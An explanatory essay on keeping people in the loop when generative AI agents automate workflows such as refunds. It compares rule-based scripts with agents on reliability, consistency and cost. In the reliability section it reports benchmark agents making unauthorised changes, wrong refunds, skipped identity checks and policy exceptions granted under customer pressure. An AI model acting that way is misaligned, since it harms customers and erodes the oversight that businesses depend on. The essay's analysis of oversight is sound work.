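# Human oversight of generative AI in automated workflows

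## Two ways to automate a workflow, and the case for keeping a person in it

A workflow is a sequence of steps that leads from a request to a result, such as settling an insurance claim, opening a bank account or deciding on a refund. Companies used software to run workflows long before generative AI, and much of the vocabulary dates from that time. *Terminology & Glossary* (1996), published by the Workflow Management Coalition, a non-profit standards body, defines a business process as a set of linked activities that serve a business objective. An activity is one logical step, and a case is a single run through the process, such as one insurance claim. In the glossary, "workflow" strictly means the automation of the process, with documents and tasks passing between participants under procedural rules. The coalition's reference model also allows for workflows that people organise by hand,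 and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product and engineering teams, uses the word simply for the steps that meet a user's goal. This looser sense is useful for comparing methods of automation, because the steps can stay the same while who or what carries them out changes.

For decades, each task in a workflow was done either by a person or by a program in which people had written every step. Generative models, here mostly large language models, offer a second way to automate, producing text, code or actions from an open-ended instruction. Their strengths and weaknesses seem to be the reverse of the older software's, so people usually conclude that a person must stay in the process to check what the model does. That is plausible, but whether it follows depends on details that are easier to see in one concrete workflow.

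### A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day

A hypothetical online shop for household goods receives 1,000 refund requests a day. For each one, a person or a program finds the order, compares the request with the refund policy, decides whether to grant it, pays any refund due, writes to the customer and updates the records. The shop refunds unused goods returned within 30 days of delivery, and goods that arrived damaged if the customer reports the damage within the same 30 days.

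One request concerns a kettle that the customer sent back unused. The warehouse scanned the return 12 days after delivery. Requests like this come in all day.

Another customer writes 41 days after the delivery of a box of six glasses. She was in hospital when the parcel came, a neighbour took it in, and when she opened it one glass was broken. She would like to keep the other five and get a refund for the broken one. Whoever wrote the policy had considered damage and lateness, but not a customer who could not have opened the parcel sooner or a refund for only part of a box.

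### How a rule decides

Rule-based automation is software that follows steps and conditions people wrote in advance. One common form is robotic process automation (RPA). *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) describes it as a family of tools that work through the screens of other programs, much as an employee would. The shop's order and payment systems stay as they are, and the bot clicks through both, applying if-then-else rules to structured data such as dates and order numbers.

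This works well for the kettle. The software reads the delivery date and the warehouse scan, confirms that 12 is less than 30 and that the item is unused, and pays the refund.

What happens to the request for the glasses depends on how the programmers set up the software. If the refund form has a field for the delivery date and a menu of reasons, the software declines the request because 41 is more than 30. The hospital stay has no effect, because no condition refers to it. If the programmers added a branch that sends every request with a long free-text message to the staff, a clerk gets the letter instead. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) describe this second kind of outcome in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, where they write that an unforeseen situation may force an automated system to halt or to depend on further human input. The first outcome is more troublesome because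 nothing halts and nobody learns that the case was unusual. Van der Aalst and colleagues warned of a similar problem. When circumstances change, bots can start to make wrong decisions, and this may go unnoticed for some time.

Writing more rules helps only up to a point, because of what van der Aalst and colleagues call the long tail of work. They write that about 20% of case types typically account for 80% of cases, and that these are worth automating. The remaining cases spread over many types, each too rare to justify the programming. RPA makes it economical to automate some of these rarer types, and people handle the rest. The 80/20 split is a rule of thumb, so an organization would have to count its own requests. Rules also need upkeep. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experimental comparison of RPA with agents in healthcare, cites earlier work in which periodic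 changes to web pages required frequent reconfiguration, although *Robotic Process Automation* had held out the hope that bots would adapt to a new screen layout as people do.

### How a model and an agent decide

An employee could paste the policy, the order record and the customer's letter into a chat window and ask a generative model what to do. For the kettle, the model would very probably recommend a refund. It would also produce an answer for the glasses, even without anyone having foreseen the hospital stay. It might recommend refunding a sixth of the price because the customer reported the damage as soon as she could, declining because of the 30-day limit, or refunding the whole box under a hardship clause that the policy does not contain. Each answer would be equally fluent, and the model might give a different one if run again on the same letter.

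Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, engineers connect it to tools. The model writes a call to a tool, for example a refund function, with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program, which holds the passwords and the function, runs the call and can feed the result back to the model for its next output.

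Engineers can make that connection tight or loose. In a fixed workflow with model steps, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and calls the model only at marked points. The shop's code would fetch the order record, send it to the model with the policy and the letter, read "refund", "part refund" or "decline" from the reply, and trigger any payment. The model cannot skip the lookup or write to the courier, because the code gives it no way to do either. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word "workflow" only for systems of this type. One of its examples is a model that sorts customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, each with its own downstream process.

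According to Weber, many established automation platforms, including RPA platforms, now have ready-made blocks that call a model to draft a reply, summarise a message or route it to the right employee. An event or a schedule typically starts these workflows, which then run unattended except at any checkpoints the designer may add. At a checkpoint, a person inspects intermediate results, either every time or only when a decision is critical or the confidence score is low.

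An agent is a generative model that chooses its next steps and acts through tools until it judges the task done. Nobody fixes the number or order of the steps in advance. Suppose the shop gives an agent access to the order records, the courier's tracking page, the customer's inbox and the refund function. For the kettle, it might look up the order, find the warehouse scan, issue the refund and stop. For the glasses, it might check who signed for the parcel, ask the customer for a photograph, look up the price of a single glass, refund that amount and add a note to the file. It could also skip the photograph, or issue the refund and order a replacement glass too.

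That freedom makes an agent useful but also risky. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they give predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems whose steps can't be specified in advance. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. If the shop's agent misreads the courier's page early on, every later step builds on the misreading. Such errors can also have wider effects than a bad paragraph in a chat window. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which reports on a global bank's comparison of ten agent platforms, stresses that agents change the state of other systems, so their errors pass into records and into the decisions that depend on them. A wrong entry for the glasses could lead the shop to bill the courier for damage the courier didn't cause.

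Dumas and colleagues distinguish between performing an activity and orchestrating the process, which means deciding what comes next. The word "automation" covers both. A person, a set of rules or an agent can fill either role. In classic RPA, rules fill both. In a fixed workflow with model steps, rules orchestrate while a model performs some of the activities. A fully autonomous agent does both. Most of the deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were fixed workflows with model steps, and they advise buyers to look for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. On that advice, a model should not decide about the kettle if a date comparison is enough.

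Weber reports that the terminology for agents has not converged, and adopts a minimal definition that counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. OpenAI excludes applications that use a language model without letting it control the workflow, such as simple chatbots. The narrower definition fits the argument about oversight better, because checking an agent means reviewing a series of actions, some of them already complete, rather than the single answer a chatbot gives.

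The boundary between rules and models also matters in law. Under *Recital 12* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the definition of an AI system excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. The ability to infer distinguishes an AI system. On that reading, the date comparison for the kettle falls outside the definition, while a model that evaluates a letter about a hospital stay looks like a clear case of inference.

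### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the common argument for human review runs as follows.

1. Rule-based automation is consistent, but it covers only the cases its authors foresaw.
2. Generative models also cover unforeseen cases, but they err in ways that are hard to predict.
3. A person who checks the model's output will catch enough of its errors.
4. Checking costs less than the errors it prevents.

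A person should therefore stay in the loop, meaning that they must act before an output takes effect. This makes the model a tool for the worker rather than a replacement.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about machines. To test them, a researcher has to give rules and models the same requests, more than once, and include requests that the rules' writers never considered. "Consistent" in premise 1 does not mean correct, since the shop's rule would consistently turn away every customer who had been in hospital. "Cover" in premise 2 is also ambiguous, because attempting the case of the glasses is a much weaker achievement than settling it properly. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026), a study of IT operations in financial services, argues that language-model agents have broken down the old division of tasks into automatable and not automatable, because agents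 can attempt tasks from the second group, with varying success. There is at least some agreement about the unpredictability of errors. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists fabricated information and flawed code among the failures of current systems and finds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. That finding leaves open how many errors a given workflow would see.

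Premise 3 is a claim about people, so measuring the model alone cannot establish it. Testing it requires experiments in which the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and counts how many the reviewers stop. The kind of error also matters. A clerk who knows the policy will spot an invented hardship clause, but a partial refund based on a misread courier page looks reasonable until the clerk opens the page. Practical guides tend to assume this premise. In its guide, OpenAI calls human intervention a critical safeguard and recommends human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions such as large refunds, but gives no figure for how many bad refunds a reviewer would stop. It also treats this oversight as provisional, to last until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, a condition the common argument usually omits.

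Premise 4 is about costs, so the evidence for it has to come from the particular business: how long a check takes, what the reviewer earns, and how much a wrong refund or a wrong refusal loses. Assessing it also requires a result for premise 3, because only the errors that the reviewer catches count as prevented. "Enough" in premise 3, in turn, has no definite meaning until someone puts a price on a missed error. Both premises may also hold for some requests and fail for others, so that checking is worth the cost for expensive furniture but not for kettles.

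Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the first conclusion, because they only compare a model with a reviewer to a model without one. The shop could also use no model, and let a rule decide about the kettle and a clerk about the glasses. *Robotic Process Automation* describes roughly this division of labour. A case for the reviewed model has to show that it works better than this arrangement too.

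The second conclusion goes further, from how a shop checks its refunds to what happens to the people who used to decide them. The best-known version of the idea comes from the makers of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Weber reports their explanation that the product is a copilot rather than an autopilot, and that developers should review the generated code before running it. But a shop that once employed ten refund clerks could keep one as a reviewer and dismiss the other nine. A person would still review every refund, yet the model would have replaced most of the workers. The word "tool" may not fit even for the clerk who stays. Dumas and colleagues class an activity as manual as long as a human is the main actor, even if software fills in the data. A clerk who reads the letter about the glasses and settles on a sixth of the price, with the model's draft at hand, meets that test,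 but a clerk who releases 1,000 proposals a day probably does not.

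## Consistency, correctness and reliability

Premise 1 of the argument for human review is that rules are consistent, and premise 2 is that the errors of generative models are hard to predict. Both premises conflate different properties, and a system can have some of these without having others. A deterministic system produces the same output, character for character, whenever it gets the same input. Run-to-run consistency is looser and requires only the same result when a task is repeated under the same conditions. Correctness means that the result is right. A robust system keeps performing when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the phrasing of a letter or the name of a data field. A system is predictable if people can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong.

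The shop's 30-day rule is deterministic, and therefore consistent, but not always correct. A model that always refunds the kettle but words its reply differently each time is consistent without being deterministic. A model that correctly handles a carefully written letter about the broken glass, but fails when the same customer types "1 glass smashed, was in hosp, refund pls", is correct on the original wording but not robust. A model that decides only 60% of requests correctly could still be predictable if it assigned low confidence to the other 40%.

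"Reliability" is the least settled of these terms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, defines it as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here means limits on the harm when a system fails. The broader definition suits questions about oversight better, because an organization deciding where to place a reviewer has to know where failures will occur and how bad they will be, as well as how often the model succeeds.

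### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Two runs on the same input can produce different tokens at any step, and because each later token depends on the text so far, a small early difference can lead to a different decision. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same text.

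In practice it does, and Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 back to 1,000. If it adds 4 three times this way, the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the three 4s together first, it gets 12, and the total of 1,012 rounds to 1,010. In the paper's own example, adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

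The order of the additions can change between two runs mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of each batch depends on traffic. To keep all the cores of the graphics processor busy, the software splits up the additions one way for a small batch and another way for a large one. A customer's letter may thus go through slightly different arithmetic on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet Sunday night, although nothing from the other requests leaks into it. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can swap them. Many accounts instead blame the processor's parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order. He shows that this is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives identical results, and a model's ordinary computation contains no step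 that depends on which core finishes first.

Horace He measured this nondeterminism by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference made the outputs inconsistent but not incorrect.

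He replaced the low-level programs that do the arithmetic with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new versions took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation. That implementation also lets users fix the random seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even at higher sampling temperatures. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) addresses the rounding itself, with software that stores the model's weights in 16-bit precision to save memory but does all the calculations in 32-bit.

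With deterministic inference, an engineer can replay a disputed refund and see exactly what the model produced. But a model that misreads the policy will repeat the error whenever it gets the same input. Determinism also doesn't limit how much the answer can change when the input changes, and customers rarely write identical letters. "One of the six glasses was broken" and "1 glass out of 6 arrived smashed" are different inputs, and a fully deterministic model could grant one request and decline the other. New hardware or software can also alter the arithmetic, as He notes, and an agent that reads the courier's tracking page gets a new input whenever the page changes. The wording of the letter doesn't affect the shop's date rule, because the rule doesn't use the letter.

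### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

To find out how much the variation matters, a tester has to run the same task several times and count how often the agent succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this with simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The retail part of the benchmark is about as close to the refund shop as a public benchmark gets. It has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can write to the database, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools.

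Pass@k and pass^k both summarise repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work in which someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, such as writing code that comes with automatic tests. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits customer service, where each customer gets a single attempt and the business needs all of them to succeed.

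If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Take an agent that succeeds in four of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs, of which six contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. For k = 1 both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level, and pass^k can only fall or stay level.

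Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% in the retail part. Those results are now out of date, but the measure is still used. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate so that weak and strong agents can have comparable consistency scores.

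### Two systems that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose the shop is choosing between two systems that each decide 90% of refund requests correctly. The steady system always fails on the same 10% of requests and always succeeds on the rest, while the erratic system has a 90% chance of success on every request.

| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
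| Pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Pass^8 | 90% | about 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A system that succeeds on 90% of runs has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, if the runs are independent. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking each task's success rate p over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results over all tasks. A task with a 90% success rate scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a high score doesn't show that a system is correct.

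Both systems make about 100 mistakes a day on the shop's 1,000 requests, but they need different oversight. Suppose the steady system mishandles every request for part of a box and no others. Once the shop notices, it can send those 100 requests to a clerk and leave the other 900 to the system. Until then, the same group of customers loses out every day. Running the system again won't expose the fault, because it repeats its answer, so someone has to compare its decisions with correct ones for each type of request.

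The erratic system's mistakes don't fall into any such group, so a clerk who wants to catch them all has to check all 1,000 requests. Running every request twice would reduce the checking but miss some mistakes. If each decision is either "grant" or "decline", and if errors in separate runs are independent, the shop can give the clerk only the requests on which the two runs disagree. That comes to about 180 requests a day. In about ten others, both runs will be wrong and nobody will notice. Independence is a strong assumption, which the shop would have to check.

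A single test before launch shows how the steady system will treat a request, but the erratic system can pass that test and later fail on the same request. The erratic system also treats people unequally in a way that is hard to defend. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, and they point to the damage to the airline's reputation and its possible legal liability. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs autonomously. This argument assumes that the person using the assistant will catch its failures, which is premise 3.

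### A reliability profile of 15 models

Real systems fall somewhere between steady and erratic. The most thorough attempt to place them on that range is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and process control, where engineers have long had to certify systems whose failures kill people. They turned these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

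| Dimension | Metric | Formula or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Action types | 1 minus the average divergence between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Action order | 1 minus the average edit distance between the action sequences of two runs |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
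| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and field names ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, over bands of similar confidence |
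| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, counting only tasks that have one |

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80%. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model can have one quality without the other. One that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which requests a clerk should see. One that reports 99% for every right answer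 and 95% for every wrong one is badly overconfident, but its confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, subtracted here from 1 so that higher is better, rewards both qualities. The model that always reports 70% scores 0.79, while one with the same success rate that reports 95% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones scores 0.97.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this average because good behaviour in 99% of cases could otherwise hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

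The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was set to zero except for reasoning models, which don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In a further set of runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. To assess safety, GPT-4o read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken rules.

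Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was the weakest part, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run but in varying order, which makes an audit harder even when the result is right. Costs also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, and often less. One suggested explanation is that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more.

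Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. With five runs per task, the formula implies that the model had mixed results on only about five to seven of the 26 tasks, and always succeeded or always failed on the others. If its chance of success had been 79.5% on every task, the expected consistency score would have been about 0.48. In this setting, GPT-5.5 is therefore closer to the steady system than the erratic one, which should make its weak spots easier to find in advance. The model did worse on GAIA, which involves the open web. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists an accuracy of 62.8% there and an overall consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks. An agent that works only with the shop's own records may therefore behave more steadily than one that also has to search the web.

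Most models were robust to simulated faults and changed data formats, but their sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely. Rephrasing had little effect on most leading models in the airline tasks, but it made several much less accurate on GAIA. The paper's explanation is that a misread instruction can do little damage when only a few tool calls are valid, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

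GPT-5.5 has a perfect 1.000 for prompt robustness on the airline tasks, but this doesn't show that each task has the same outcome after the prompt is reworded. The score compares total accuracy before and after the rewording, so a task that starts to succeed can offset one that starts to fail. Rewording could therefore change the decision on a customer's request from "grant" to "decline" without lowering the score.

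Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially in Anthropic's Claude family. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. A model with good calibration but poor discrimination can estimate how often it fails overall but can't identify which tasks it fails. Even the improvement on τ-bench is hard to rely on. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether accuracy on that benchmark would rise if agents skipped the tasks they were least confident about. Most models did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 made a modest gain. GPT-5.5 has a discrimination score of 0.720, compared with 0.5 for chance. Any plan to send low-confidence cases to a clerk depends more on discrimination than on calibration.

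Recent models violate rules much less often than earlier ones. On τ-bench, the judge looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and policies bent under customer pressure. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which is a problem for a shop that processes refunds. GPT-5.5 has an overall safety score of 0.96, but this combines a compliance score of 0.936 with a harm severity score of 0.400, where a higher score means less harm. The judge therefore found violations in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

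### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks are a narrow base, as the authors acknowledge, and 26 airline tasks are very few. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might produce a different reliability profile. They used a language model to judge safety, which introduces its own errors. They also note that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

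Five runs per task are also few, and they make an erratic system look more consistent than it is. At a true success rate of 90%, all five runs often succeed by luck, so the expected measured outcome consistency is about 0.71, although the true value is 0.64. Older figures need particular care because, according to the published paper, four readers found a mistake in how a preprint described the calculation of outcome consistency. Normal Tech's *New Paper*, which announced the draft, also covers 14 models instead of 15.

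In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that they can't give this probability for agents, because nobody has defined what counts as a failure, which demands an agent will face or under what conditions. Their metrics can be used to compare models, but not to predict, for example, how many mistaken refunds a shop's agent will issue next month.

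A more basic objection is that all this measurement may be unnecessary, because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can state full confidence every time without error. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but call it practically vacuous, since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building harder ones. They argue that below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can still differ as the steady and erratic systems do, and only the steady one allows targeted repairs.

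That reply is right, but it slightly understates the merit of the objection. Above 50% accuracy, the lowest possible outcome consistency rises with accuracy, reaching 0.64 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.96 for one that is right 99% of the time. So models do become consistent once they are capable enough. But a model that is 99% accurate would still make ten mistakes a day in the shop, and the clerk could not tell from its accuracy where to look for them. Accuracy on one set of wordings also doesn't guarantee accuracy on others.

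Some evidence also suggests that a newer model can be worse at routine work. In July 2026 the data company Toloka published its own test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 711 fixed business workflows, graded only by the exact final state of a database. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that at matched effort settings the variant Sol scored about four points below GPT-5.5 and the variant Terra about seven to nine points below, although both beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent benchmarks. In the workflows that GPT-5.5 had handled reliably and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions or wrong values written to a record. This is one vendor's test and has yet to be replicated. If the result holds up, an organization that has identified where a consistent system fails would have to check again after every upgrade, because the new model may fail on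 types of request that were safe to leave unreviewed under the old one.

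## Rules and generative models compared on the same work

Premises 1 and 2 are about how agents compare with rules, but benchmarks such as τ-bench score only agents. In two experiments that gave a script and an agent the same work, the script did better, partly because most of the websites used did not change.

### Fetching breast-scan reports from a web portal

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, a Brazilian team automated a task for a breast specialist, who needed to collect her patients' 2024 and 2025 mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's old web portal. The portal lists exams under inconsistent titles, contains duplicates, and mixes the reports with similarly named pre-operative letters that she did not want.

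The team wrote a script with Playwright, a library for controlling a web browser from code. It also built an agent that chooses its own clicks using Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model from Google. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. For each exam on the portal, they had to decide whether to download the report. Each system made 456 decisions over the two rounds, and downloading was right in 142 of them.

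| Measure | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| F1 score | 98.27% | 94.48% |
| Wrong downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Missed reports | 0 | 5 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Difference in accuracy between rounds | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |

The F1 score combines the share of downloads that were correct with the share of wanted reports that the system found. It is stricter than accuracy here because it ignores the 300 or so documents that each system correctly did not download.

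Some of the portal's pages contain several frames, which are pages within a page. The script made all five of its mistakes by picking the wrong frame or one that was still loading. The programmers corrected the selection code and saw no further mistakes of this type.

Nobody has explained the agent's 16 mistakes. It missed five reports, all in the first round. The published differences between rounds imply that it made 12 mistakes in the first round and four in the second, while the script made three in one round and two in the other. The agent was therefore almost as accurate as the script in the second round, but a clinic can't tell in advance whether a given week will be like the first round or the second. The paper also says the agent fetched every expected exam for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory, which can't be true of the first round.

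The agent also relied on rules. It used the same date and keyword filters as the script, and a programmed tool saved the reports and screened out the unwanted letters. Without these aids, a small model might well have made more mistakes. A larger model would probably have made fewer, but each call would have cost more, so the script's advantage in running costs might have grown. The team lists a comparison of different models as future work.

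It matters more that the portal kept its layout throughout, as the team acknowledges, because this meant the experiment could not test whether the agent would adapt to changes. The cost figures also cover servers and model calls but leave out programmers' time, and the script would need more of that time if the portal were redesigned. The experiment does show that a small model had no advantage in quality, speed or running cost over a well-tuned script on a stable site.

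### Three office tasks and a form that moves

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) included development time in its comparison of UiPath, a commercial RPA product, with an Anthropic agent that operates a computer through screenshots. The agent ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4, and the tasks came from a website of RPA practice exercises.

| Task | Script: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Script: time per run | Agent: time per run | Script: development | Agent: development |
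|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet data into a web form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | none | 40 min | none |
| Report when a share price drops below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Extract data from four invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

With only ten runs per task, the differences in success rate were not statistically significant, but some of the agent's failures followed a pattern. In the invoice task, it sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, and those runs typically failed.

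The development times are rough because one developer built each script once, but they still show when an agent might pay for itself. The invoice script took 225 minutes longer to develop than the agent's prompt, which comes to $225 if a developer costs $60 an hour. An agent run cost about $0.28, so that saving would pay for about 800 runs, ignoring the cost of failed ones. A company that does the task once a week would take 15 years to spend the saving, but the refund shop, with 1,000 requests a day, would spend it before the end of the first day.

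The script succeeded in all ten runs of the form task, even though the fields change places after every round, which ought to favour an agent. As *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains, RPA tools identify the logical elements of a page, such as a particular input field, and don't rely on screen coordinates. A well-built script can therefore handle a field that moves, but it could fail if a field disappears or splits into two.

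The agent also kept finding the right fields as they moved, until its software froze. It lost its context when the researchers refreshed the session, and they gave up after one run. The failure counts against a test version of a product in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about whether agents adapt better than scripts.

### What happens when a website changes

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) present a more demanding test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They set up seven websites and wrote 519 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same instruction and correct result, but in one the site works normally and in the other it contains a complication that a competent user could notice and work around. The complications include hidden buttons, temporary server errors, decoy records and false "Saved" messages. A program then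 checks in the site's data whether the agent made all the required changes and no forbidden ones.

The complications lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The best agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. Each agent failed between 40% and 68% of the tasks it had solved on the normal site. People who tried 140 of the tasks lost 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 points when they repeated the task immediately afterwards.

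The agents coped with some surprises, but much worse than people did. This weakens the claim in premise 2 that generative models can handle unforeseen cases. The researchers didn't test scripts, so the result doesn't show that scripts would have done better. A script written for the normal site would presumably have failed wherever a complication blocked its path, unless its programmers had foreseen it. They could have foreseen some complications, such as temporary server errors, because programmers routinely make scripts retry a request after one.

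A model can also acquire a script's weakness to changes in page design. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) gave agents the same tasks on six versions of each of three websites, with designs from different eras of the internet. Agents that worked from images of the page were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after further training on a single version. An organization that trains an agent on its own screens to improve its accuracy may therefore lose some of the flexibility it wanted an agent for.

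### Stopping, carrying on and claiming success

The success rate is a poor measure of how much trouble a failure causes. A failure is usually least harmful when it makes a script stop. If the button the script needs is missing, it reports an error, and staff know which case needs attention. The work is late, but nobody has to search for the mistake.

A script that carries on after an error is worse than one that stops. The Brazilian script sometimes saved something other than the report it was supposed to save. In the refund shop, the courier might redesign its tracking page so that the dispatch date appears where the delivery date used to be. The script would then count the 30 days from the wrong date and turn away customers who were still in time. Because each refusal would look normal, staff would find the fault only if they compared some decisions with the courier's records or if enough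 customers complained.

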